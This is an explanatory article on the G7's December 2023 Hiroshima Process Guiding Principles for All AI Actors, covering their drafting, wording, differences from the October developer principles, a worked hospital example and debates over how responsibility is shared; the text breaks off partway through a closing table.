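# The G7 Hiroshima Process Guiding Principles for All AI Actors (December 2023)

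## How the G7 came to write principles for all AI actors

The Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors are twelve voluntary principles for the people and organisations that design, develop, deploy, provide or use the most advanced AI systems. The digital and technology ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) endorsed them on 1 December 2023. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. Eleven of the principles come from a text for AI developers that G7 leaders had welcomed on 30 October 2023. The twelfth, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks, was new. Because the two sets have nearly identical titles, they are called the October principles and the December principles here.

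### Generative AI reaches the G7 agenda

The G7 opened an international discussion of AI principles in 2016, as its digital ministers recalled in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) after meeting in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. That discussion helped lead to the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards for its mostly wealthy members. The declaration covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in one paragraph near the end. The ministers wanted to assess the technology soon, and planned talks on governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Most of the declaration concerned other matters, such as data flows, submarine cables and competition.

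Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit of 19–21 May, the leaders turned this plan into an instruction to ministers. In paragraph 38 of their communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they tasked ministers with establishing the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. It would cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which runs practical AI projects. Governments were under pressure to act. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had told US lawmakers that same week that regulating AI was essential.

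The leaders also acknowledged in paragraph 38 that "approaches and policy instruments" may vary across G7 members. The ministers had said the same in Takasaki, and both groups repeated it in December. So from the start, the process aimed for common principles that each government could pursue in its own way, rather than a shared law.

### Developers first, everyone else by the end of the year

At an online meeting on 7 September, the ministers decided to present principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems to the leaders first. Overall principles for all AI actors would follow by the end of the year, as part of a wider policy framework. In that day's statement, the G7 (2023) said that various AI actors share the responsibility for dealing with AI risks, and that principles for all of them, "including AI developers, deployers, and users", would be important. But developers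 of advanced systems "play a critical role in this moment", and the ministers considered a code of conduct for them one of the world's most urgent priorities, given how fast the technology was improving.

The ministers' only stated reason for putting the text for developers first was that it was more urgent. They did not claim that deployers or users carry less responsibility. They may also have had a practical reason, though they did not state one. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that most global companies developing advanced AI are based in a G7 country. That makes developers a small group that these governments can easily reach, while deployers and users are everywhere.

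The September statement included ten draft principles for development and a one-sentence promise that the process would also produce principles "for deployment and use". In December, the ministers extended the developers' list to all AI actors, where relevant, and added one new principle. Readers of the September statement could reasonably have expected a second list written for deployers and users. The short time between September and December was probably one reason the ministers didn't write one.

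In early October G7 representatives met informally in Kyoto, alongside the UN's Internet Governance Forum, and agreed on a draft for public comment. The leaders published the result on 30 October. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they welcomed the principles, which now numbered eleven, including a new one on data, privacy and intellectual property, and a voluntary Code of Conduct that turns the principles into recommended actions for developers. They told their ministers to speed up work on the wider framework and finish it by the end of the year, to consult governments and outside groups beyond the G7, and to draw up a work plan.

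The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), a web page published the same day, listed the principles for all AI actors as one of the framework's four pillars, although they did not exist yet. The page also described the October principles as guidance for organisations "developing and using" the most advanced systems, but their title mentions only developers, so the distinction between the two texts was already unclear.

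### The December package

The ministers met again by video on the evening of 1 December, Japan time, with Japan's communications minister, Suzuki Junji, chairing the AI discussion. According to the Japanese communications ministry's press release, *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), all seven countries and the EU took part, along with the OECD and GPAI. They adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four elements:

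1. *An OECD report on generative AI.* The OECD's staff wrote it from G7 members' input, and it identifies shared concerns, such as disinformation and privacy, and opportunities, such as higher productivity and better healthcare.
2. *The guiding principles.* This element holds both the October principles for developers and the December principles for all AI actors.
3. *The Code of Conduct.* It gives developers more detailed recommendations under eleven of the twelve principles, and has no counterpart to the twelfth.
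4. *Project-based cooperation.* The OECD, GPAI, the UN's educational and cultural agency UNESCO and others run joint projects, among them a Global Challenge to test ideas for countering disinformation.

Only the December principles and the details of the joint projects were new that day. In their statement after the meeting, the ministers called the package the first successful international framework to address the effects of advanced AI with both principles and a code of conduct (G7, 2023). The claim to be first depends on combining the two, since the OECD describes its 2019 recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The ministers also agreed on a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. They would seek support from more governments, encourage AI actors to follow the principles, and develop a proposal for monitoring how developers apply the Code.

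On 6 December, the leaders endorsed the outcomes of the ministers' meeting, "notably" the framework and the work plan. They did so in a few paragraphs of the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023), a long statement mostly about Ukraine, the Middle East, China, climate and trade. The endorsement therefore covers the December principles as part of the package but does not name them. The leaders also called on AI actors to support the "Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles", without specifying which set. They probably meant the December set, because they were addressing AI actors in general and the ministers had used "International Guiding Principles" as their short name for it five days earlier.

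### Who and what the terms cover

Neither set of principles defines "AI actor", but the ministers wrote that both build on the OECD AI Principles, so the OECD's definition is the obvious one to consult. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines AI actors as everyone with an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, and counts among them "organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI".

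A private person who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not seem to be an AI actor under this definition, although the words "individuals" and "operate" suggest that they might be. In the OECD's current text, revised in May 2024, the lifecycle phases run from planning, data collection and model building through testing and deployment to operating, monitoring and retiring the system. Typing a question is not obviously any of these, and "operate and monitor" sounds like the job of whoever keeps the service running. The OECD also uses a broader term, "stakeholders", for everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, and asks AI actors to make stakeholders aware when they are interacting with an AI system. The person asking for a recipe seems to be one of the stakeholders who should receive that notice.

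The later *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) similarly distinguishes companies that operate a system for customers from companies that use AI in their own operations, products and services. That guidance is for enterprises, so it does not show how to classify a private individual.

The G7 ministers used the term "AI actors" more broadly than the OECD's definition requires. In September they counted users as AI actors, and in December they applied the principles to the "use" of advanced AI, adding that users of open-source systems are not exempt. It is less clear whether they meant to include private users, because the September statement also refers to "organizations" that develop, deploy and use AI. The December text does not exclude private users, and is more naturally read as including them. They would be expected to do very little, since the ministers wanted the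 principles applied in proportion to the system's risk and the actor's role.

"Advanced AI system" is just as loosely defined. The G7 uses the term for the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced generative AI and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability. CSIS suggests that the G7 probably wanted room for future advances. As a result, a model that was clearly in this category in 2023 may not be today.

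The ministers listed five activities (design, development, deployment, provision and use) without defining any of them. For example, a company that trains a language model is the *developer*. A software firm that builds the model into a program for writing patient letters and sells it to hospitals is, in Japanese usage, the *provider*. (EU law uses "provider" differently, mainly for whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) A hospital that puts the program to work in its clinics is the *deployer*. The clerk who drafts letters with it is a *user*, and so is the hospital to the extent that it relies on the letters. One organisation can have several of these roles at once, and a large AI company often has all of them.

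### What endorsement binds anyone to do

The G7's endorsement does not make the December principles legally binding. They are soft law, meaning agreed rules that carry no legal penalty, so the hospital in the example does not break the law merely by ignoring them. The ministers also did not set up a body to hear complaints.

The December principles are at the weaker end of soft law. The ministers "encourage" all AI actors to follow them "as relevant, as appropriate", whereas they more firmly "call on" developers to commit to applying the Code of Conduct. They also planned a public list of the organisations that make that commitment and tools to help hold them to it, which led to the Reporting Framework that the OECD has run since February 2025. They planned no such list for the December principles, so deployers had no equivalent way to commit to them publicly.

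The governments took on somewhat more, but only as a political commitment to promote the principles, review them and update them as necessary. They did not promise to legislate. The ministers said the principles "can inform" policymaking, and in September they had left each jurisdiction free to choose laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture. Existing and planned laws were unaffected. The Law Society of Ireland's *G7 deal on 'guiding principles' for AI* (2023) reported the European Commission's position that the October texts would complement the binding rules of the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

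The Code of Conduct has no legal force, but CSIS argues that it can still have legal effects. Companies may follow it as a standard of good corporate governance or to prepare for future regulation, private contracts may refer to it, and courts may consider it when deciding civil liability. This is plausible for the Code, which is fairly specific, but less so for the December principles. Most of them are a single sentence long and apply only where appropriate, so it would be hard for a court to find that a deployer had fallen short of one. Supporters see the lack of legal force as a strength. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the process as an example of a "third way" that relies more on stewardship and openness than on strict enforcement.

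### How the December text reached the public

Press coverage made the text sound more like rules for users than it was. The Japanese daily *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that the ministers had agreed on guidelines for developers and guidelines for users, "including corporations and individuals", whom they urged to use AI responsibly. Asia News Network published the report in English on 4 December as *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023). Most of the report was about disinformation. False information and the manipulation of public opinion were the top concerns about generative AI in a Japanese government survey of G7 countries, and elections were due in 2024 in Taiwan, the European Union and the United States. The newspaper did say that the guidelines were not legally binding, and concluded that each country urgently needed its own rules.

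In a 2024 English-language article, the Government of Japan described the content more accurately, as principles mainly for developers together with a call on users to improve their digital literacy. It was less careful about the Code of Conduct, which it presented as a list of actions that developers "must abide by". In the same article, Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, stressed how quickly the G7 had reached agreement, in about seven months, while the technology was moving fast.

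The most informative account from the time is *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* ("On the Hiroshima AI Process", 2023), a set of Japanese slides by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry wrote that the eleven existing items *can* apply to all actors as appropriate, which is slightly weaker than "should be applied" in the English text. It described the twelfth item as relating to users, although the English text addresses that item to AI actors in general, including developers. In a footnote, the ministry added that the G7 had left the wording of the October principles unchanged and that the new set would stand alongside them. The English statement does not spell out this decision.

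## What the December text says and how it differs from the October text

The December text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, is two pages long. The October text, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, is five pages long, although it has one fewer principle. The ministers copied the headlines of the eleven October principles word for word and dropped nearly all the text around them. They then added three numbered paragraphs and a twelfth principle.

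### The three numbered paragraphs

In the first paragraph, the ministers emphasise that all AI actors have responsibilities in promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI. They recognise that these responsibilities differ across the lifecycle and that actors have different needs. These needs matter most for deployers, who usually depend on a developer or supplier to tell them what a system can and cannot do. The ministers then encourage all AI actors "to read and understand" the October principles, taking account of their capacity and role.

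The second paragraph introduces the eleven older principles, which "should be applied to all AI actors". They apply "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms", and cover design, development, deployment, provision and use. The ministers concede that "some elements are only possible to apply to" developers, but don't identify those elements.

The third paragraph adds that AI actors should follow the twelfth principle as well.

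The October text already contained the sentence "These principles should apply to all AI actors, when and as applicable", as did an earlier draft, the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The ministers acknowledged this in December, writing in the surrounding framework that the eleven principles should reach all actors "as previously stated".

The December text adds "provision", which brings in firms that build a model into a product and sell it. The October list of activities did not clearly cover them. "In appropriate forms" allows an actor to apply a principle in a smaller or different way. Under the October wording, a hospital might have decided that public reporting on AI systems did not apply to it. The December wording lets it do a modest version, such as explaining on its website where it uses AI. So this qualifier may extend the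 principles' reach as well as soften them. The concession about developers, by contrast, gives everyone else a reason to skip the harder items.

| | October principles | December principles |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | Organisations developing advanced AI, according to the title; organisations "developing and using" it, according to the introduction | All AI actors |
| Principles | Eleven | The same eleven, plus a twelfth |
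| Application to other actors | "when and as applicable" | "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms" |
| Activities | Design, development, deployment, use | Design, development, deployment, provision, use |
| Elements only for developers | Not mentioned | Acknowledged, but not listed |
| Explanation under the eleven principles | At least a paragraph under each | None |
| Human rights | A passage for organisations, companies and states | None |
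| Unacceptable systems | Organisations should not develop or deploy them | None |
| Digital literacy | Part of one sentence under the ninth principle | The main subject of the twelfth principle |
| Monitoring | The G7 commits to proposing tools for it | None |

### What the ministers left out

Much of the explanation missing from the December text was for developers. Under the first principle, for example, the October text recommends that developers keep datasets and design decisions traceable and use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults.

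But the December text, though written for all AI actors, omits some guidance that actors other than developers would need. Under the second principle of the October text, organisations should use AI systems as intended, watch for incidents after deployment and record those that people report. Under the third, developers' reports should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output. Under the seventh, the G7 encourages labels or disclaimers that let people know they are dealing with an AI system. The remaining text still reads as if it were written for developers. The fourth principle, for instance, is about sharing information "among organizations developing advanced AI systems".

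The December principles also leave out the October passage on human rights, and the phrase "human rights" does not appear in them. In October, the G7 wrote that organisations should respect human rights, the rule of law, due process, fairness and democracy when they design, develop and deploy advanced AI. It added that states "must abide by" their obligations under international human rights law, and that companies should follow the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises.

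The third omitted passage is the closest thing to a prohibition in either text. In October, the G7 wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or put safety, security or human rights at substantial risk. Because this covers deployment, it matters to a police force or a hospital as well as to an AI laboratory. The earlier draft also named systems used to commit human rights abuses.

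The ministers probably did not mean to abandon any of this. They kept the October principles in force and described the two sets as complementary. But they only encourage deployers to *read and understand* the October principles, which is less than asking them to respect the limits in those principles. A deployer could also read all twelve December headlines without learning that those limits exist. The G7 calls both sets living documents, but *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, includes no revised version of either among its official documents to mid-2026.

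### The twelfth principle, clause by clause

The ministers explained only the twelfth principle, in two sentences that follow its headline, "Promote and contribute to trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI systems".

The ministers begin the first sentence by stating that AI actors "should seek opportunities to improve their own" digital literacy, training and awareness. This applies to a developer's engineers as well as to an office worker using a chatbot. The ministers set no level to reach, so a person who looks for a suitable course and finds none has arguably done what they ask.

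The same sentence also covers the literacy of others, "where appropriate", but the ministers do not say who these others are. The obvious candidates are an employer's staff and a software firm's customers, because the employer and the firm decide how those people encounter the system. A private user would rarely have anyone to teach.

The sentence ends with what people should learn about, including how advanced AI may worsen existing risks or create new ones. The only example is the spread of disinformation, which is more relevant to a member of the public than to a hospital, where a more pressing risk is that a letter omits a diagnosis or contains an invented one. But the ministers introduced the example with "e.g.", so other risks count too.

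In the second sentence, the ministers encourage "all relevant AI actors" to work together and share information, where appropriate, to find and address new risks and weaknesses in advanced AI. This goes further than the fourth principle, whose wording centres on developers. The October explanation of the second principle encouraged organisations to consider making it easier for users and third parties to report problems, and the December text complements this by encouraging those users to share what they find. It does not specify who should receive the information or what a report should contain.

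Under its ninth principle, the October text already stated that organisations should "support digital literacy initiatives". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) expands this to education and training for the public, including students and workers, so that people can benefit from AI and understand its limitations. The Code also recommends that organisations train their own staff in their duties and in the organisation's risk management practices.

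Teaching other people about AI and training staff were existing ideas. The December text adds that all AI actors should also improve their own understanding, and that actors other than developers should help to spot new risks. The ministers also gave the subject its own principle, whereas the October text covered it in half a sentence of a principle about climate change, health and education.

*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes the December set as eleven principles on design, development, deployment and provision, plus one on use. This captures the emphasis, but the ministers extended the first eleven to use as well. A user who reads only the twelfth would miss, for example, the principle on protecting personal data.

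### How strong the wording is

Neither text contains the word "shall". In a submission to the UN's International Law Commission, the United States quoted a treaty law handbook's observation that most states use words such as "shall", "agree" and "undertake" when they intend to conclude a treaty. Writers of technical standards similarly use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015, *KANBrief 2/15*). The standards convention does not govern G7 documents, but it is a reasonable guide to how lawyers and engineers will read them.

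The verbs in the December principles get weaker as the text becomes more specific:

- The eleven older principles "should be applied", a phrase that leaves open who has to apply them.
- AI actors "should follow" the twelfth principle. This is more direct, and the ministers attached no "as appropriate" to it.
- Under that principle, actors "should seek opportunities" to improve literacy, which asks for an effort and not a result.
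- On sharing information, they "are encouraged" to act, and only if they are "relevant" and only "as appropriate".

The October text made a firmer appeal: "we call on organizations to abide by the following principles". In December, the G7 ministers only encouraged actors in general. They reserved "call on" for developers, in connection with the Code of Conduct, as the leaders had in their 30 October statement (G7, 2023).

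For a hospital or a software firm, the December appeal may therefore be weaker than the October one, if the October text was meant for organisations "using" advanced AI, as its introduction suggests. If the October text was meant only for developers, as its title suggests, it made no appeal to other actors that the December text could weaken. In either case, the ministers' request to follow the eleven principles was no firmer than the leaders'.

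### Risk, role and open-source models

The ministers also set two rules for applying the principles. Both rules are in the surrounding framework, not in the two-page document.

Under the December text, what an organization or person should do depends on both risk and role, whereas the October text mentioned only risk. A hospital that uses a model to plan canteen menus has less to do than one that uses the same model for discharge letters, and in both cases the developer's work differs from the hospital's. Risk and role can also suggest different levels of responsibility. A doctor has a small role in an AI system's life cycle but may be the last person to check its output before it affects a patient. The ministers did not explain how to weigh the two.

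The second rule is that anyone who uses "open-sourced" advanced AI is "not exempt" from the "relevant principles". Anyone can download an open model and run it without a contract or a supplier. Without this rule, such users might have argued that the principles applied only to companies with products and customers. The rule adds no new duties, and the word "relevant" leaves room for judgement about which principles apply.

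A deployer of an open model may take over much of a supplier's work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own premises. (Open-weight means the developer publishes the trained model, though not necessarily the training data. The ministers did not define "open-sourced", but presumably meant to include such models.) After a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, the hospital made the assistant available to all staff, and 1,028 people used it over five months, mostly to find information, summarise records and draft notes. They gave less feedback than the pilot group had, and Yuksel concluded that voluntary reports need to be supplemented with automated monitoring. Because the hospital runs the model on its own servers, it cannot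 simply leave that monitoring to an outside supplier.

### An example: drafting discharge letters

Suppose a hospital buys a program from a software firm, and the program uses another company's language model to draft discharge letters. These letters tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital and what should happen next. In a small Welsh trial, critical care clinicians using AI spent 54% less time writing them, according to Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70% in Welsh NHS trial* (2026).

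A Dutch case has almost the same structure as the example. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool from Epic, which supplies the hospital's record system. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. Epic chose the model, which the hospital could not change, and kept the exact wording of its instructions to the model confidential.

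The researchers compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by the tool. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. They found the AI summaries about as correct as the doctors' but less complete. Both clinicians trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the unedited AI version in 85.3%. In routine use, doctors at the hospital have to review and edit each draft.

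The following division of the principles among actors is an interpretation based on the December headlines and the October explanations. The ministers made no such division. A dash means the actor has little or nothing to do under that principle.

| Principle | Model developer | Software firm | Hospital | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and reduce risks | Tests the model | Tests the letter program | Tries it on its own cases first | – |
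| 2. Handle problems after deployment | Fixes the model | Fixes the program and passes on reports | Monitors errors and keeps records | Uses it only as intended and reports errors |
| 3. Report capabilities and limits | Publishes a report on the model | Explains the program's limits | Tells patients where it uses AI | – |
| 4. Share information on incidents | Shares with other developers and governments | Tells the developer and other customers | Tells the firm | – |
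| 5. Adopt risk and privacy policies | For the model | For the program | For checking drafts and handling data | Follows the hospital's policy |
| 6. Secure the system | Protects the model | Protects the link to patient records | Controls who has access | Protects own login |
| 7. Identify AI-generated content | Develops technical methods | Marks drafts as AI-generated | Decides what the final letter discloses | – |
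| 8. Prioritise safety research | Main responsibility | Some, on its own program | Optional | – |
| 9. Develop AI for global challenges | Main responsibility | Some, through health products | – | – |
| 10. Support technical standards | Helps to write them | Applies them | Asks for them when buying | – |
| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | Manages training data | Limits what it sends to the model | Protects patient records | Enters no unnecessary data |
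| 12. Improve literacy and share risks | Explains the model's risks | Trains customers | Trains staff | Learns where drafts go wrong and tells others |

The first principle shows why it is hard to say which elements only a developer can apply. The Dutch hospital could not examine how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, but it tested what the tool wrote about the hospital's patients. It had more control over data protection, where it ruled out human review of the data by outside companies and involved its privacy officers throughout. Microsoft, which hosted the model, has no column in the table, but it would share at least the work on security.

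The doctor has the fewest entries but does one of the most important jobs, comparing the draft with the patient's record before signing it. No December headline mentions checking an AI system's output. The closest matches are "responsible use" in the twelfth principle and the October advice to use systems as intended, since this program is meant to produce drafts, not finished letters. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, in their *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), likewise expect businesses that use AI to keep to the provider's intended use.

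The seventh principle is the hardest to apply. It is unclear whether the letter still counts as AI-generated content once a doctor has rewritten half of the draft and signed it. The family doctor who receives it might want to know that software wrote the first version, particularly if such drafts tend to leave things out. The October text encourages labels for people who are interacting with an AI system, which does not quite describe reading a letter, and the December text includes only the principle's headline.

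The principles also may not apply to this tool, because they cover only the most advanced AI systems and by late 2026 GPT-4o was far behind the strongest models. A hospital still using it could argue that the principles did not apply, although a diagnosis missing from a letter would be just as dangerous for the patient.

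## Who should answer for the risks of advanced AI: developers, deployers or users

Suppose the hospital's program leaves a diagnosis out of a discharge letter, the hospital doctor signs the letter, and the patient's family doctor then stops a medicine the patient needs. The developer built a model that sometimes omits things, the software firm sold a program based on it, the hospital deployed that program, and the hospital doctor missed the error. All four have responsibilities under the December principles, but the ministers did not explain how much each should answer for.

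The three main positions are that all actors share responsibility for the risks of advanced AI, that developers should answer for them first, and that the law should give each role its own binding duties. These positions overlap, and some supporters hold parts of more than one.

### Shared responsibility

The G7 ministers and Japan's government hold that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for managing the risks of advanced AI. The best argument for this is that many harms depend on circumstances the developer cannot see. A developer does not know whether a hospital's doctors have ten minutes or one to check a draft the model wrote, or whether a user will post a realistic video as a joke or as news.

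The Government of Japan explained that somewhat abstract wording allowed people with different perspectives to agree on it. According to a *Yomiuri Shimbun* report republished by Asia News Network, G7 countries with different positions on regulation moved ahead because they all saw false information as an urgent threat. Callegari and Alaamer write in *Diverging paths to AI governance* that countries still building their AI institutions can align with shared principles before they pass laws.

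One objection is that making everyone responsible leaves no one in particular responsible. A developer can point to a hospital's duty to check an AI system, and the hospital to the developer's duty to test it. The ministers could reply that they wanted the principles applied in proportion to risk and role, and planned monitoring only for developers, so they did not treat a clerk and OpenAI as equally responsible. But because they never assigned the tasks, the developer and the hospital can still each leave a task to the other.

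### Developers first

Only the organisation that trains a model can examine all its training data, change its behaviour in every product that uses it, or build a mark into everything the model produces. If the developer fixes a fault, every hospital that uses the model benefits. Otherwise each hospital has to find the fault and work around it. The ministers partly accepted this argument when they put the principles and code of conduct for developers ahead of the principles for all AI actors.

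Gerundino, Hearn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a policy brief for the G7, argue that a few dominant companies drive AI development and increase its risks by putting profit and power first. They recommend three measures aimed mainly at development:

- The G7 should help standards bodies to specify types of risk, testing methods, the documents developers must produce and ways to judge the results.
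- Governments should set up an international research organisation, inspired partly by the physics laboratory CERN, to build advanced AI safely and counterbalance the large companies.
- The people who build AI should receive a broader education that includes ethics and human values.

People who favour this position may also worry that developers could come under less pressure to make their systems safer if governments concentrate on what users should learn. A company would probably rather fund a course on spotting fake videos than delay a product to make it safer.

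The ministers could reply that they kept the October principles and the Code of Conduct in full, so developers have no less to do on paper. Some faults also appear only in use. The Dutch hospital tested the tool on its own patients and found that the tool's summaries were less complete than the doctors', which OpenAI could not have done alone. Gerundino and colleagues also give deployers and users some responsibility, since they want education to cover development, deployment and use.

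### Binding duties for each role

Supporters of binding law argue that voluntary principles are too vague to change what organisations do. For example, theқualifier "as appropriate" lets the hospital decide for itself when the principles apply. Habuka and Socol de la Osa accept that soft law helps companies prevent risks, but point out that nothing guarantees companies will follow it. They describe a growing movement towards binding rules, particularly for high-risk systems.

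The European Union has written such rules into its AI Act. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the software firm in the example would normally be the provider, because it sells the letter program under its own name, and the hospital would be the deployer. Anyone with grounds to believe that either has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The maximum fine for breaching many of the duties is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

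Binding rules can be slow and expensive, as the EU has acknowledged. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Legislators wrote in its preamble that delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations had made compliance harder than expected.

Companies that sell the same technology worldwide also worry about conflicting rules. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta raised this at a June 2025 panel, which the digital policy site Digital Watch summarised in *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). Responding to concerns about the reach of the EU AI Act, Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission said that it regulates particular uses of AI and that 80–85% of AI systems would be unaffected. This should reassure businesses, but it also means that few binding duties apply to most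 AI systems, so voluntary principles matter more for them.

### Criticism of the December text

Commentators have mostly written about the Hiroshima AI Process as a whole or about the Code of Conduct, and seem to have paid little attention to the December principles. Five months after the ministers added the twelfth principle, Gerundino and colleagues still referred to "the 11 principles". The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is meant for deployers, but its outline of the G7 framework lists the October principles for developers and not the December ones.

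The proposals for reform are also mostly about the Code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest a common vocabulary, stronger risk management, consistent standards across the lifecycle, better ways to involve outside groups, redress for people harmed by AI, and guidelines for governments' use of it. Two of these would also help with the December text. A common vocabulary could settle who counts as a deployer or a user, and redress would give the patient in the example a way to seek a remedy. At the June 2025 panel, speakers from government, industry and the OECD agreed that the priority was to put existing principles into practice. Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY wanted reliable, repeatable ways to assess AI systems.

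The two objections that apply most directly to the December text are that it may dilute developers' responsibilities and that its qualifiers make it easy to ignore. Both are based on the text's wording rather than on evidence about its effects. To confirm them, a critic would need to show that a developer had done less, or a deployer had disregarded a principle, because of that wording.

### Who could have stopped a false tsunami video

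The ministers gave disinformation as their example of a risk that advanced AI can make worse, so it is a fair test of the three positions. Digital Watch mentions in *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure* that, after a major earthquake in Russia, an AI-generated video falsely showing tsunami waves in Japan drew more than 39 million views. Several actors have a chance to prevent the harm from a video like this.

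The developer could train the model to refuse requests for tsunami videos, but a hoaxer's request looks the same as one from a film-maker or a teacher preparing an evacuation drill. A video becomes disinformation only when someone presents it as real. Marking every video as AI-generated is more promising, because the developer can do it without knowing what the video is for. But the mark has to survive editing, and someone who runs an open-weight model may be able to turn it off.

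The firm that runs the video app can keep the mark in place, act on reports and close accounts. It sees more than the developer does, but it usually can't see where the video ends up.

*The person who makes the video* knows it is false and could choose not to post it. This person is the most to blame and the least likely to follow a voluntary principle. The AI Act may not help much either, because its duties for deployers do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes money from the views would find it harder to rely on that exemption.

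The platform can slow the spread by labelling the video, removing it or no longer recommending it. But the December principles arguably do not cover the platform in this role, because hosting a video is not designing, developing, deploying, providing or using advanced AI.

*The person who shares it* is probably not an AI actor either, because passing on a finished video is not using the system that made it. They could check the source first, but have good reason to hurry if a wave might be coming. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* drew attention to Originator Profile, a technology for confirming that online information is authentic, which could make checking quicker.

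The case therefore gives some support for placing primary responsibility on developers, at least for marking. It also supports sharing responsibility, since a mark is of little use if nobody downstream displays it or looks for it. But the December principles omit, or at best barely cover, two of the actors who matter most once the video is online.

The developer can do much more when the content is harmful in itself. In July 2026, the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators listed possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. A deployer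 breaks the ban only by deliberately using a system to make such material. This divides responsibility more clearly than anything in the December 2023 text, and it follows what each side can control.

### Whether literacy training works

The ministers' main answer for users was digital literacy. Two experiments suggest how far training can help people to recognise AI-generated images.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five simple kinds of training with 1,200 people in the United States: written tips on the signs of a deepfake, visual demonstrations of those signs, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes such images. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfakes from real images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real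 images.

*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a much smaller effect. The researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a training or control group and asked them to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. Both groups were about equally accurate at first. After a short training session, the trained group was 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the control group. It seemed to get better at spotting fake faces but worse at recognising real ones.

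The larger experiment deserves more weight, but the loss of accuracy on real faces is a serious concern. Training that simply makes people call more things fake could do harm in an emergency, because a person who has learned to doubt dramatic videos might also doubt a real video of an approaching tsunami.

Training can also go out of date, because tips based on one image generator's mistakes become less useful when a newer generator doesn't make them. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, a study of people who are exceptionally good with faces, used images from StyleGAN3, which was the state of the art when the researchers collected their data.

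These experiments also differ greatly from the work of checking drafts in a hospital. A fake face may have a strange ear or background, but nothing on the page looks odd when a diagnosis is missing. The doctor has to know that drafts tend to omit things and then compare the draft with the patient's record. Training might well help, but experiments on faces do not measure how much. For disinformation, the experiments suggest that literacy is a useful addition to marking videos and slowing their spread, but a poor substitute for either.

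### The literacy duty in EU law

Article 4 of the AI Act is the closest legal counterpart to the twelfth principle. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the required measures to ones that "support the development of AI literacy".

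| | Twelfth principle | Article 4, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | All AI actors, probably including private users | Providers and deployers, but not individuals using AI privately |
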